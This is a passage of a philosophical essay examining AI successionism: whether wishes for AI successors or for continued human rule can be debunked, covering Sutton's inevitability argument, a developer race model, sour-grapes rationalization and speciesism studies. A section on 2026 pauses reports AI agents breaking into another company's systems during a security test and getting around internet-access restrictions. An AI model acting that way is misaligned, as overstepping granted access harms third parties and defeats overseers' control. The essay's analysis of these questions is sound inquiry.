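Both halves of this argument have a gap. An AI might discover what is good and not care, as a con man may know that he is hurting people. And if goodness is not part of the universe, it may still depend on what creatures like us care about, as many anti-realists think. Our friends and children would then matter because they matter to somebody, and losing them would be a real loss.

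Davis writes that secular thought has failed to replace religion as a source of meaning in life. A debunker could say that this explains her conclusion, since people who long for a cosmic purpose will be drawn to one whether or not it exists. That longing may well attract readers to the essay. But Davis's use of Nozick shows that she doesn't accept just any grand purpose, and showing what is wrong with this one requires an argument about finches.

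### San Francisco, mathematics and the moral circle

The critique that distinguishes control successionism from experiential successionism also traces the cultural sources of both. It starts with San Francisco, where human life can look wretched compared with everything else. A visitor sees sick and homeless people on the pavement and an ineffective city government, but also driverless taxis and a beautiful bay. Someone who generalizes from this might conclude that humans need replacing.

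The author also blames the wish for AI successors on a distrust of human judgment. Many institutions, such as the boards that review medical studies, prefer fixed procedures to personal decisions, partly because nobody can blame an official who followed the procedure. A person who obeys an AI escapes responsibility even more completely.

The author thinks the deepest source of the wish for AI successors is a reverence for mathematics. A gifted child discovers a world of logic in which everything eventually makes sense, wins prizes for exploring it, and comes to find human affairs messy by comparison. The author admits to feeling this reverence too, and calls it quasi-religious without meaning that as an insult. The author also points to a long Western tradition of moral abstraction, from early Christians who thought little of earthly life to utilitarians and the campaigners who extended moral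 concern to more and more beings.

The author doesn't treat this history as a refutation, and writes that a history is "no intrinsic discredit to the idea". The history also doesn't fully explain successionism. Teslo found the view uncommon in San Francisco, Moravec worked in Pittsburgh when he published *Mind Children*, and Sutton has spent much of his career in Edmonton. Most people who love mathematics don't want machines to replace their families. Distrust of human judgment might explain why someone wants AI to govern, but that person could still want the people it governs to flourish.

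If these influences do have an effect, some of them clearly don't track the truth. The state of San Francisco's pavements depends largely on local housing and drug policy, and isn't evidence about whether humanity should survive. Reverence for mathematics is harder to dismiss, because a beautiful proof is worth studying. The author replies that enjoying a proof is evidence that a mind enjoying mathematics has value, but not that mathematics would have value if nobody were there to enjoy it. That is a good answer to people who revere abstractions, but it doesn't count against AIs that enjoy proofs, if there ever are any.

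Moral abstraction has produced some of the best changes in history, including women's rights, racial equality and better treatment of animals. Successionists appeal to the same idea. Jezos and bayeslord expect people to one day see human-centred views of intelligence as we now see the belief that the sun circles the earth. Davis notes that modern morality would have seemed alien to past civilizations, and suggests that an AI's values might seem alien to us for the same reason.

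Better values might seem strange to us, but the values of an AI that had gone wrong would too, so strangeness is no sign of progress. Earlier reformers extended moral concern to more people without withdrawing it from anyone. When women gained the vote, for example, men kept theirs. If AIs can suffer, this history supports protecting them from cruelty, but it offers no precedent for letting everyone else die out.

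Several readers thought the critique caricatured the people it was meant to explain. In one of its examples, a "forest successionist" wants to replace living trees with plastic plants and drones. One reader answered that nobody should picture a better forest that way. Loggers have cut down most of the old redwoods on the American West Coast, and a fungus has nearly wiped out the American chestnut. The reader suggested that a better forest might bring back such giants and add walkways among their branches. Another reader, who also rejected successionism, complained that the author kept calling ideas wrong without giving reasons. This reader felt no more attached to the humans of 10,000 years from now than to a civilization of AIs.

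These replies affect whether the debunking succeeds as well as whether it is fair. Bad reasoning about abstractions might explain why someone prefers plastic plants, but it doesn't explain why someone prefers a richer forest. A successionist may believe that AI civilization would resemble the richer forest. Even if he is wrong, the critic would have to explain that belief.

### Two people who changed their minds

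Yudkowsky has described in unusual detail what attracted him to a view he later abandoned. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which Jerry Pournelle answered predictions that the earth would soon run out of resources. He grew up seeing history as a struggle between scientists, who had raised living standards, and fearful people, who had opposed vaccines and steam engines. Anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits seemed to him to be on the wrong side. By 17, according to Arena, he was calling the creation of superintelligence the "Interim Meaning of Life".

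Yudkowsky's confidence first weakened in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about nanotechnology, the idea of building tiny machines atom by atom. Other enthusiasts claimed it would be easy to defend against dangerous machines, and some proposed walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon. During the argument, he noticed for the first time that technology might end intelligent life on Earth. He concluded that he must have been too attached to the benefits to see this earlier.

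But Yudkowsky still wanted to build AI as fast as possible, which he describes as doing what he had originally planned "with a different reason". He had first wanted this because AI would be wonderful, and now he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology.

This change of reasons is better evidence for a debunker than most of what critics say about successionists. When someone's reason for a conclusion fails and he quickly finds another, he probably didn't believe the conclusion for those reasons. This resembles what Kahane calls rationalization, in which a motive also determines which arguments seem convincing. Still, the new reason might have been a good one. If nanotechnology had been close and AI could have controlled it, hurrying would have made some sense.

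Yudkowsky's account is limited evidence of what caused his views. He wrote it about ten years after the events, for a blog about errors in reasoning, and may have remembered most clearly what suited the lesson. He doesn't blame his father or Pournelle, because he thinks his own personality filtered what they taught him. Pournelle, for example, had often warned that a person who seals a pressure suit carelessly in space will die. One reader of the essay, who thought he was about Yudkowsky's age, had always judged technologies case by case. Yudkowsky also says that a love of finding flaws in arguments drove him at the time, which helped him see the danger of nanotechnology. So his doubts also had a personal cause, though they may still have been correct.

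He considers a different mistake more embarrassing. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, also from 2008, he writes that he held "a mysterious view of morality" when he argued in 1997 that a superintelligence would be moral. He reasoned, roughly, that it would discover true moral values if any existed, and that if none did, nothing would be lost even if it killed everyone. This is close to Davis's argument and has the same gaps, whether or not the person making it read Pournelle as a child.

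The AI commentator David Shapiro changed his mind more recently, and opens *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) with the words "I used to believe this". He still finds the arguments compelling and expects machines to surpass humans in almost every ability that matters, because people always want better technology. But he no longer thinks it follows that machines will or should replace us. He argues that nobody would invest in a replacement for humanity, and that people might use superintelligence to perfect the human form rather than abandon it.

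Shapiro still believes in technological progress but no longer believes in succession, so for him belief in progress was not enough to produce belief in succession. Comparing his earlier and later views is informative because his upbringing and temperament stayed much the same. The comparison can't establish what caused his earlier view, since many other things in his life may have changed at the same time. Shapiro suspects Faggella of misanthropy. As a former believer, he may know whether contempt for humanity once appealed to him, but he would need evidence about Faggella to know whether it appeals to Faggella.

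People have also moved in the other direction. In 2014 Elon Musk wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. In 2025 he wrote that it increasingly appeared they were, without repeating that hope. A successionist could cite Musk as easily as a critic could cite Yudkowsky, so what persuaded each of them matters more than how many people have moved each way.

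### Does it matter if the idea resembles a religion?

Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, thinks the technology industry reuses religious ideas because people everywhere need ways to cope with death and uncertainty. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein describes Way of the Future, a church that the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski founded to worship an AI god. Levandowski closed it in 2021 but announced its return in 2023, saying it had a couple of thousand participants. Epstein also interviewed Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon who regards the resurrection of the dead and the coming technological "singularity" as the same thing. Geraci found a similar pattern in the hope of uploading minds, as an earlier section explained.

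Most of these examples involve people who expect to be saved. Levandowski hopes that his god will "help us and guide us", and Cannon looks forward to resurrection. Neither hope requires humanity to disappear, so this kind of religious longing explains handoverism or transhumanism better than it explains successionism. Davis's essay fits Epstein's account more closely, because she offers humanity a cosmic purpose that it could fulfil without surviving.

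Even a close resemblance to religion proves little. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the theory because it reminded them of Genesis, but astronomers later found strong evidence for the Big Bang. The anthropologist and technology scholar Ron Eglash (2009) makes a related objection, that academics treat the love of technology as a psychological deviance or a "spiritual deficit", when it can be a way of life as reasonable and ethical as any other.

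An idea's religious origins can still suggest which of its assumptions to check. In many religions, the most powerful being is also perfectly good. Believers don't have to explain why, but someone who expects a superintelligence to be benevolent does. In 1997, Yudkowsky assumed that great intelligence would bring goodness, and he gave up his plan to build AI as fast as possible only after he stopped believing that.

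## Do people accept AI successors because they think nobody can stop them?

People who trust in progress expect AI succession to be an improvement. A fatalist needs no such hope, because he accepts AI successors on the ground that they are coming whatever anyone does. This kind of fatalism runs together three claims:

- AI succession will happen.
- I cannot prevent it.
- It would be good.

A person can accept any of these and reject the others. A single voter can't keep a bad candidate from winning a national election, but the result is open until people vote. Everyone now alive will die, and few people think that is good. Someone who longs for AI successors may worry that governments will ban them.

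People can't be blamed for failing to prevent something they had no power to prevent, such as a flood. But their helplessness wouldn't excuse them for helping to open the floodgates, and it gives them no reason to be glad that the town flooded.

### Sutton's four premises

Richard Sutton has made the best-known argument that succession is inevitable. In 2023 he gave a talk in Shanghai called *AI succession*. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023), which treats him as an egregious example of an AI "collaborationist", quotes his advice about succession: "We should embrace it and prepare for it." Two years later he set out his reasoning to Patel in four steps:

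1. No government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view, and people don't agree about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans whom AI has augmented, is inevitable. Patel agreed with all four steps.

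Sutton's first premise is true, but stopping AI succession wouldn't require agreement about how to run the world. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although they agreed about little else. Halting superintelligence would need a similarly narrow agreement among the countries able to build it. That may be very hard to get, but Sutton's premise doesn't show that it is impossible. His third premise, that researchers won't stop at human-level intelligence, holds only if nobody makes them stop.

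The premise about understanding intelligence includes no timeline. If researchers needed another 300 years, people alive today would have little reason to feel resigned.

The last premise is the most doubtful. Humans have far more power than chimpanzees, and greater intelligence is surely a large part of the reason. Among humans, though, the most intelligent people rarely rule, and physicists who design weapons take orders from politicians who don't understand the physics. Power also depends on laws, property, how many are on each side and what the more intelligent side wants. A superintelligence that reliably served its owners would make them more powerful. Many people in AI safety doubt that anyone could keep a superintelligence serving its owners. They may therefore accept Sutton's premise, but they treat it as a reason not to build one.

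Sutton calls his four premises "clear and sure to happen". Suppose someone is 90 percent confident of each one, assuming the earlier ones are true. Her confidence in all four should be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent. That is high enough to take very seriously, but it leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one premise is false.

The conclusion is also broader than it sounds, because it includes augmented humans. If our great-grandchildren had implants that improved their memories, Sutton could count that as succession, and many people who reject AI successionism wouldn't object to it.

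### From "inevitable" to "embrace it"

In the interview, Sutton separated his prediction from his opinion of it. He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, that he was only trying to be realistic, and that he encouraged people to think positively. But in the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he writes that people can regard AI as a stage the universe was bound to reach, and that they should then embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Like the argument from the "will of the universe", this moves from what will happen to what people should welcome without giving a reason.

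*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) makes this objection to several technologists, including Sutton, who seem to assume that people should welcome whatever evolution is tending towards. It adds that even someone who wants an intergalactic civilization has no need to hurry. With slower AI development, that civilization would lose at most a few colonized galaxies a year, which is very little compared with the risk of building the wrong successor.

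But Sutton doesn't rely only on inevitability. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes a 2015 talk in which he asked his audience to suppose that everything fails and AI kills us all, and then asked whether it was so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life. He told the magazine that our understanding and consciousness could go on "without meat humans". If he really thinks so little would be lost, succession presumably wouldn't trouble him even if he learned that a treaty could prevent it, and fatalism would explain little of his attitude.

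Sutton also thinks people should be modest about how much they try to control. He told Patel that humans shouldn't feel that being here first entitles them to a good future, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, since other people will want something else and conflict will follow. He would rather people worked on their own goals and families. But building a superintelligence would push everyone's future in a particular direction, including the futures of people who only wanted to look after their families. Earlier in the interview, Sutton had said he was open to change. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that he would want to know which kind he was getting before he agreed to it.

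### Is the future already written?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, use the history of technology to argue for inevitability. They run Mechanize, a company that hopes to speed up the automation of work. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley more than to a ship's captain who can choose a destination, which is how people like to think of it. Barriers can delay the water, they write, but won't keep it from reaching the valley floor.

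Their evidence is that people keep inventing the same things. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process the world still uses to smelt aluminium. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Civilizations converge as well. The Aztecs had developed separately from the Spanish for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, but they too had irrigated fields, currency, street grids and officials who collected taxes.

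These examples show that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had given up, people would have used Gray's telephone. Similarly, an engineer probably wouldn't stop AI by leaving her laboratory. But the examples don't show that a society has to use an invention in a particular way. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals but never used carts, probably because they had no animals to pull them. The Aztecs are better evidence for another part of the argument, that societies may suffer badly if they lack their rivals' technology.

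Barnett and colleagues also discuss cases where people seem to have rejected a technology. The United States almost stopped building nuclear power stations, but they say this was easy because coal and gas did the same job. Nobody clones human beings, but cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage, and only about a generation has passed since it became feasible. They think nuclear weapons are a better test because nothing else could replace them. Many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. They conclude from such cases that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

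This is much narrower than the claim that the course of civilization is fixed, which the history of nuclear weapons only partly supports. Nobody prevented their invention, but many countries that could have built them didn't. Only nine countries have them, and no country has used one in war since 1945. People who fear AI succession also care about what happens after the invention, so even this much control over AI would matter to them.

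The larger gap is that Barnett and colleagues are writing about jobs. They compare a cleaner who has a better vacuum with a robot that cleans the room alone, and point out that a company could send a thousand robots to a thousand rooms. The company's owner makes more money by replacing his cleaners this way, but a president who lets an AI replace her loses her office. A society could automate every job and still hold elections in which only humans vote. Competition might force leaders to delegate more and more anyway, as Dean Ball fears it will force managers to, but the history of aluminium doesn't show that.

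Barnett and colleagues argue that full automation is good because of its benefits, such as longer lives, material abundance and perhaps an end to chronic pain, not because it is inevitable. They need this argument because they admit that people may be able to delay a technology. If full automation would be terrible, a 30-year delay would spare a generation from it. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it, but that is still a large choice. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes their sentence about this choice as an example of ideas that make human obsolescence look like "destiny rather than defeat".

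### A race between two developers

A simple model shows how each developer can be unable to prevent an outcome alone, even though nobody has to consider that outcome good. Two companies, A and B, must each decide whether to stop or continue developing more powerful AI. The numbers represent how good each result is for each company.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
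| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by continuing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B stops and 1 instead of 0 if B continues. B can reason the same way, so both continue and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An employee of A who says "if we stop, they will do it anyway" is right about B, and an employee of B could say the same about A. Both may conclude that the result is inevitable, but that is not a reason to favour it. It is the worst result in the table for the two companies combined.

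The result also depends on rules that people can change. If a government fined a company more than 1 for continuing, both companies would do best to stop. Companies might even stop without a government if they could observe each other and faced the choice repeatedly. Suppose each company stops until the other continues, and from then on always continues. Let *d* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. If both companies always stop, each can expect a total of 3 / (1 − *d*). A company that continues while the other stops gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + *d* / (1 − *d*). Stopping is at least as good whenever *d* is one third or more.

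This solution may work unusually badly for AI. If the first company to build a superintelligence wins for good, the loser gets no later round in which to retaliate. Cheating may also be hard to detect, since a company can train a model in private.

The table assumes, however, that a company wants to win. If a lone winner would probably lose control of its own AI, winning might be worth only 2. Each company would then prefer to stop if the other stopped, and would continue only if it feared the other would. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B stops. Stopping is worth 3*p* to A, while continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should stop if *p* is more than one half. Two companies with these payoffs would therefore continue if they were fatalistic, even though both would stop if they trusted each other.

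In this second version, fatalism helps produce the outcome fatalists predict. This makes it hard to debunk, because the belief that rivals will continue may be accurate and well supported. But the rivals continue partly because they believe the same about everyone else, so the belief's accuracy doesn't show that nobody could have stopped.

### How an expected outcome comes to look better

Fatalism can also affect what people want. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants that shift unintentionally to fit what a person thinks he can get. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to like what one can't avoid, as a patient who has to give up salt might learn to like unsalted food. A successionist with adaptive preferences would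 first have concluded that humans can't keep control of the future, and then come to feel that control wasn't worth much.

In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002), Kay, Jimenez and Jost tested whether people adjust to political outcomes before they happen. Shortly before the 2000 US presidential election, they surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans. They varied how likely a victory for George W. Bush or Al Gore seemed in the survey, then asked how desirable each result would be. The more likely a candidate seemed to win, the more desirable Democrats and Republicans rated him, even if they opposed him. Across two studies, people adjusted their judgments only when they cared about the outcome.

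Because the researchers chose what each participant read, the difference in perceived odds must have caused the difference in ratings. That cause was also clearly off-track. News that Bush or Gore was ahead made that candidate look better, but it contained no information about who would govern well. If predictions about AI affect people in the same way, their approval of succession is weaker evidence that it would be good.

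The psychologist Kristin Laurin later studied how people respond when an expected change arrives. Her 2018 paper, *Inaugurating Rationalization*, reports three field studies, one of them preregistered. She compared people's attitudes shortly before and in the days just after San Francisco banned plastic water bottles, Ontario banned smoking in certain places, and Donald Trump became president. People rationalized each change more once it had taken effect, although they had known it was coming. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, Laurin says that as soon as an expected event happens, people do more to twist their perceptions so that they feel better about it.

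Laurin couldn't randomly assign people to live under a ban, so her studies are weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would be. Still, a few days is little time for people to learn about how a policy works, or for a new president to do much.

Her finding makes it harder to explain successionism as rationalization. The voters in 2000 were days away from a result and the San Franciscans had a date for their ban, but AI succession has no date, and many people who expect it think it may be decades off. If people adjust mostly when a change takes effect, the prospect of AI rule should only modestly change what they want now. The effect should be larger among people who think superintelligence is months away, as some in San Francisco do.

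Rationalization also varies with the person and the subject. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, while attitudes shifted less after the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. Sometimes people react to a restriction by wanting the lost freedom more. Their reaction may depend partly on whether the restriction looks final. If so, telling people that AI succession is inevitable would make them less likely to resist it.

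The studies imply that if a government put an AI in charge and polled its citizens a month later, approval would probably have risen just because the AI was now in power, even if it governed no better than its predecessors. Supporters of the handover could not treat that rise as proof that people had been wrong to object.

### The employee who would have preferred something else

Someone can be a fatalist about AI rule without rationalizing it as good. The laboratory employee Teslo describes called it "not my preferred outcome" but spoke of superintelligence as something "we cannot stop". Teslo was struck by how casually he said this, as if he were mentioning the tides.

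He still prefers human control to AI rule. If believing that AI rule is unavoidable had made him like it more, one would expect him to have found something good about it by now, but he says only that it is better than everyone dying. His casual tone may mean only that he has had this thought many times. So he doesn't have a wish for AI successors that a critic could debunk.

His factual beliefs include that nobody can stop superintelligence now and that humans can't stay in charge after it arrives. He may hold these beliefs because he knows more about AI than most people, in which case his job counts in their favour. But they are also convenient, because if superintelligence could be stopped, he would have to ask why he is still helping to build it. According to dissonance theory, described in an earlier section, he can use the belief that "we cannot stop" as a further justification for work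 he might otherwise find hard to defend.

*Overly convenient clusters* uses the fox again to describe this trap. Once the fox sees how comforting it would be if the grapes were out of reach, he is more tempted to conclude that they are, even though he might be able to get them with a ladder or a hook. The employee could guard against this by asking what he would expect to see if superintelligence *could* be stopped, and whether he has looked for it.

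### Musk and the bootloader

Elon Musk's position has shifted further than the employee's. Teslo writes that Musk first took an interest in AI as a way to fight Larry Page's successionism. According to Parekh, Musk feared in 2015 that humans would end up as AI's pet Labrador. On 5 October 2026, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

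*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions to Musk's post. The AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying and took it to mean that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball also took Musk to mean that humanity was building a successor species. Parekh, however, classes Musk among the resigned, and Teslo says only that Musk seems to have made peace with the possibility.

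The wording allows both readings. "Great success" sounds like something a person hopes for, and the employee would be unlikely to describe AI rule that way. But a doctor can call a painless death a good outcome for a dying patient without wishing the patient were dying. Similarly, Musk may have meant that this is the best humans can do if they are only a bootloader. He also didn't write that humans would or should disappear, and superintelligence could spread to other stars while people went on living on Earth.

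The order of Musk's statements fits adaptive preferences, because his prediction came years before his attitude changed. In 2014 he already thought it increasingly probable that humans were just a bootloader, but he hoped they were not. In 2025 he left out the hope, and in 2026 he described the bootloader's job as a success. But in those years he also founded an AI company, which gave him a builder's motives for liking the idea, and he may have heard arguments that persuaded him. Three short posts are not enough to show which of these changed his attitude. A better test would be how he would feel if he became convinced that humans could keep control after all. Relief would suggest that he had only been resigned to AI successors, while disappointment would mean that he had come to want them, whatever first led him to expect them.

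### What happened when companies paused

The employee's belief that "we cannot stop" became easier to test in 2026, because companies did stop some of their work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI, says the company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause of its most capable models after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after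 agent bypasses internet curbs*.

Both companies paused while competitors were free to carry on. In the simple race model, a company that stops alone gets the worst possible result, so real developers evidently have more freedom to pause than that model implies. A two-week pause sets a company back far less than dropping out, and a company that keeps training unsafe models may face lawsuits, regulation or a disaster of its own.

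These pauses don't refute Barnett and colleagues, who expect barriers to delay development. OpenAI restarted its largest run, and within a week it began releasing a new flagship model. Each pause followed a safety problem and was meant to last only until the company fixed it. A stronger test would be a pause that held for a year or more while a rival was catching up, and companies seem reluctant to promise one. In February, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

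Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed that problem in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Neither company committed to the other two steps, which would change the race itself. Evaluators can make a later agreement easier to check, but admitting them doesn't oblige a company to slow down.

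Musk responded to the essay with "Dario is right" about three weeks before he posted about the bootloader. If he meant both, he thinks people can affect how fast AI develops and still regards its spread to the stars as a success, so he would not be a pure fatalist.

Donald Trump rejected slowing down AI development at the end of September, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. Without the American government's support, a lasting pause is much less likely, because companies would have to police one another and could not bind their foreign rivals. But Trump's refusal is a political decision that he or a later president could reverse. It is evidence of what the United States will do for now, but only weak evidence that nobody could ever stop AI development.

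## Does the same method discredit the wish for humans to stay in charge?

Few people who want humans to keep deciding the course of civilization reached that view by weighing arguments. Most have probably never heard a case for AI successors and would reject the idea on first hearing it. A successionist can therefore challenge their attitude the way his critics challenge his, by naming an off-track cause for it.

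### Five possible causes

- *Loyalty to one's species.* People side with humans because they are human, much as fans support the team of the town where they grew up. If they had been intelligent machines, they would presumably have sided with machines.
- *Injured pride.* Humans are used to being the cleverest creatures on Earth. They resent the thought that something will outdo them, and so decide that a world run by something cleverer must be a bad one.
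- *The need for control.* People dislike depending on others' decisions, even when the others decide well. Many feel safer driving than flying, although flying is much safer.
- *Attachment to the status quo.* People tend to prefer the arrangements they are used to. Humans run the world now, so human rule seems normal and any alternative seems to need a special defence.
- *Evolved concern for biological descendants.* People who cared for their children left more descendants than people who neglected them. We would therefore want human heirs even if other heirs would lead better lives.

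Not all of these motives lead to a wish for human authorship. Loyalty to humans and love of one's descendants would make someone want people to survive and live well. An aligned AI ruler might arrange that, so a handoverist can want AI in charge for his grandchildren's sake. Pride, the need for control and attachment to the status quo have more to do with who governs. A successionist who debunked concern for descendants would therefore weaken opposition to human extinction more than opposition to AI rule.

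### Charity for humans, chimpanzees and dogs

Species loyalty has good experimental support, though the research concerns animals rather than AI. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, asked 140 Americans to divide 100 points between two charities, and promised to donate real money in the proportions they chose. Either charity could spare one individual a day of pain for $10. Each participant did this for three pairs of charities, with these average results:

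| Favoured charity | Points | Other charity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 68 | Animals | 32 |
| Humans with severe mental disabilities | 72 | Chimpanzees | 28 |
| Dogs | 69 | Pigs | 31 |

Participants rated humans with severe mental disabilities as less intelligent than chimpanzees and no more capable of suffering, yet gave the humans far more. The researchers also measured speciesism using a questionnaire with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." People with high scores gave more to the favoured species, even after the researchers accounted for each person's beliefs about intelligence and suffering.

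If this loyalty extends to choices between humans and machines, some people would still favour humans over an AI they believed was cleverer and equally able to suffer.

But the participants preferred dogs to pigs by as wide a margin as they preferred humans to animals, and that preference can't be loyalty to their own species. They did think dogs were more intelligent and more capable of suffering than pigs, but here too speciesism predicted their choices even after accounting for those beliefs. Some of what looks like loyalty to one's own kind may therefore be affection for familiar companions. Someone who talks to the same AI every day for ten years could come to favour it as people favour dogs.

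The experiment doesn't show that favouring humans is a mistake, either. Hopster notes in *The Speciesism Debate* (2019) that ethicists still disagree about whether it is a prejudice. A participant may have thought that people owe special care to the most vulnerable members of their own community, which is a moral view and not an error about chimpanzees.

In a separate study of about 240 people, Caviola and colleagues found that speciesism tended to accompany racism and sexism. This doesn't show that the wish for human rule belongs with them, as a successionist might conclude, because an attitude isn't wrong just because people with bad attitudes often share it. The questionnaire also covered such things as circuses and medical experiments, not government. Someone could score zero for prejudice against AI and still want only humans to hold office.

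The same study offers weak support for the status quo explanation. Speciesism had a correlation of 0.25 (where 1 is a perfect correlation) with system justification, a tendency to see existing society as fair. Controlling for people's general approval of hierarchies reduced the correlation to 0.15, which was not statistically significant.

### Is fear of AI really fear of the future?

Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, thinks attachment to the present explains most opposition to AI. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he draws on four decades of talking to audiences about the future. He writes that most people are vaguely optimistic until somebody describes a distant future in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. They can usually reassure themselves that the description is only science fiction, but he says ChatGPT made that harder.

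When people tell Hanson that they fear AIs with values unlike ours, he replies that our human descendants were never going to share our values either. Cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, roughly in step with technology and the economy, and he expects those two to change more than fifty times faster within a century or so. People alive today might then come into conflict with human descendants who are strange and much more powerful. He asks whether it can matter so much that AIs come from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting.

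This is a good challenge to anyone who fears strange machines but not equally strange great-grandchildren. Most people who responded to Hanson said that human descendants would still share far more of our values than AIs would, and he thought they couldn't explain why. But a fairly obvious explanation is that bodies and brains change much more slowly than customs, so people in very different cultures still feel pain, love their children and grieve for the dead. An AI might do none of these things. One reader also complained that Hanson's comparison gives too little weight to the death of all humans in the AI scenario. Hanson does ask people how sure they are that human descendants wouldn't kill older generations too.

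If Hanson's explanation were right, people who fear AI would also dislike other new technologies. A reader replied that he, many of his friends and Eliezer Yudkowsky welcome new technologies in general. Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm for technology supports this. The explanation may still fit much of the public, who know less about AI and campaign less against it, but Hanson's impressions of his audiences are weaker evidence than a survey would be.

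Where the explanation does fit, the cause is off-track, because people who recoil from any vividly described future will recoil from the good ones too. Hanson thinks most people would have voted against most of the changes that produced the modern world. Opposition to AI successors that comes from this recoil would be no evidence that AI successors are bad.

Hanson adds an evolutionary explanation in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). People evolved a fear of strange and powerful rivals who live alongside them, and he thinks AI triggers it by mistake, because AIs are "literally our descendants". He defines genes as whatever shapes our behaviour and that of our descendants, and argues that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least 10,000 years. AIs learn friendship, law and laughter from us, and will tend to pass them on to the AIs they build. He writes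 that natural selection doesn't favour putting your own generation ahead of future ones.

Most opponents of AI succession, however, want their grandchildren to inherit the world, so they are choosing between two kinds of heir rather than favouring their own generation. Hanson compares them to someone who would forbid people to leave Earth for fear that people in space might one day outnumber and dominate those who stayed. He thinks evolution gives us no general reason to be hostile to one kind of descendant, but he makes an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. If AIs replaced humanity, everyone's biological descendants would lose their place, so Hanson's exception would cover nearly everybody.

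### Matching the two sets of causes

The causes that critics find behind successionism seem to have opposites that could explain the wish for humans to stay in charge. The opposite of prestige is human pride, and the opposite of attachment to AIs as our children is attachment to our biological children. Faith in progress is similarly paired with attachment to the present, and fatalism with the illusion of control. Some of these pairs fit better than others.

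Prestige and pride both concern a person's own importance. A builder likes a future in which he matters more, and other people dislike one in which they matter less, whether or not AI rule would be good. Only a few people can become famous for building humanity's successors, so prestige should produce approval mainly among builders. Almost anyone's pride could suffer, but it should produce opposition mainly among people who value themselves for their intellect, such as mathematicians and novelists. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions. Chess gives some reason to doubt that pride explains much, because computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and people still play, follow human tournaments and happily train with the programs.

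People who seem to be reacting out of injured pride may also be responding to a real loss. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* lists agency, relevance and creative achievement among the things people value for their own sake. If these help make a life good, losing them is a direct reason against AI rule. A surgeon who has to stop operating misses her work partly because it was worth doing. Fame may also be good for a person who builds an AI successor, but he can hardly ask everyone else to give up the future for it.

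The two wishes are most alike in favouring one's own children, whether made or born. An engineer who favours heirs he built and a parent who favours heirs she bore both do so because the heirs are their own, so Page's accusation of partiality applies to both. One reader of Kulveit's post called human chauvinism and AI chauvinism "isomorphic", meaning they have the same structure.

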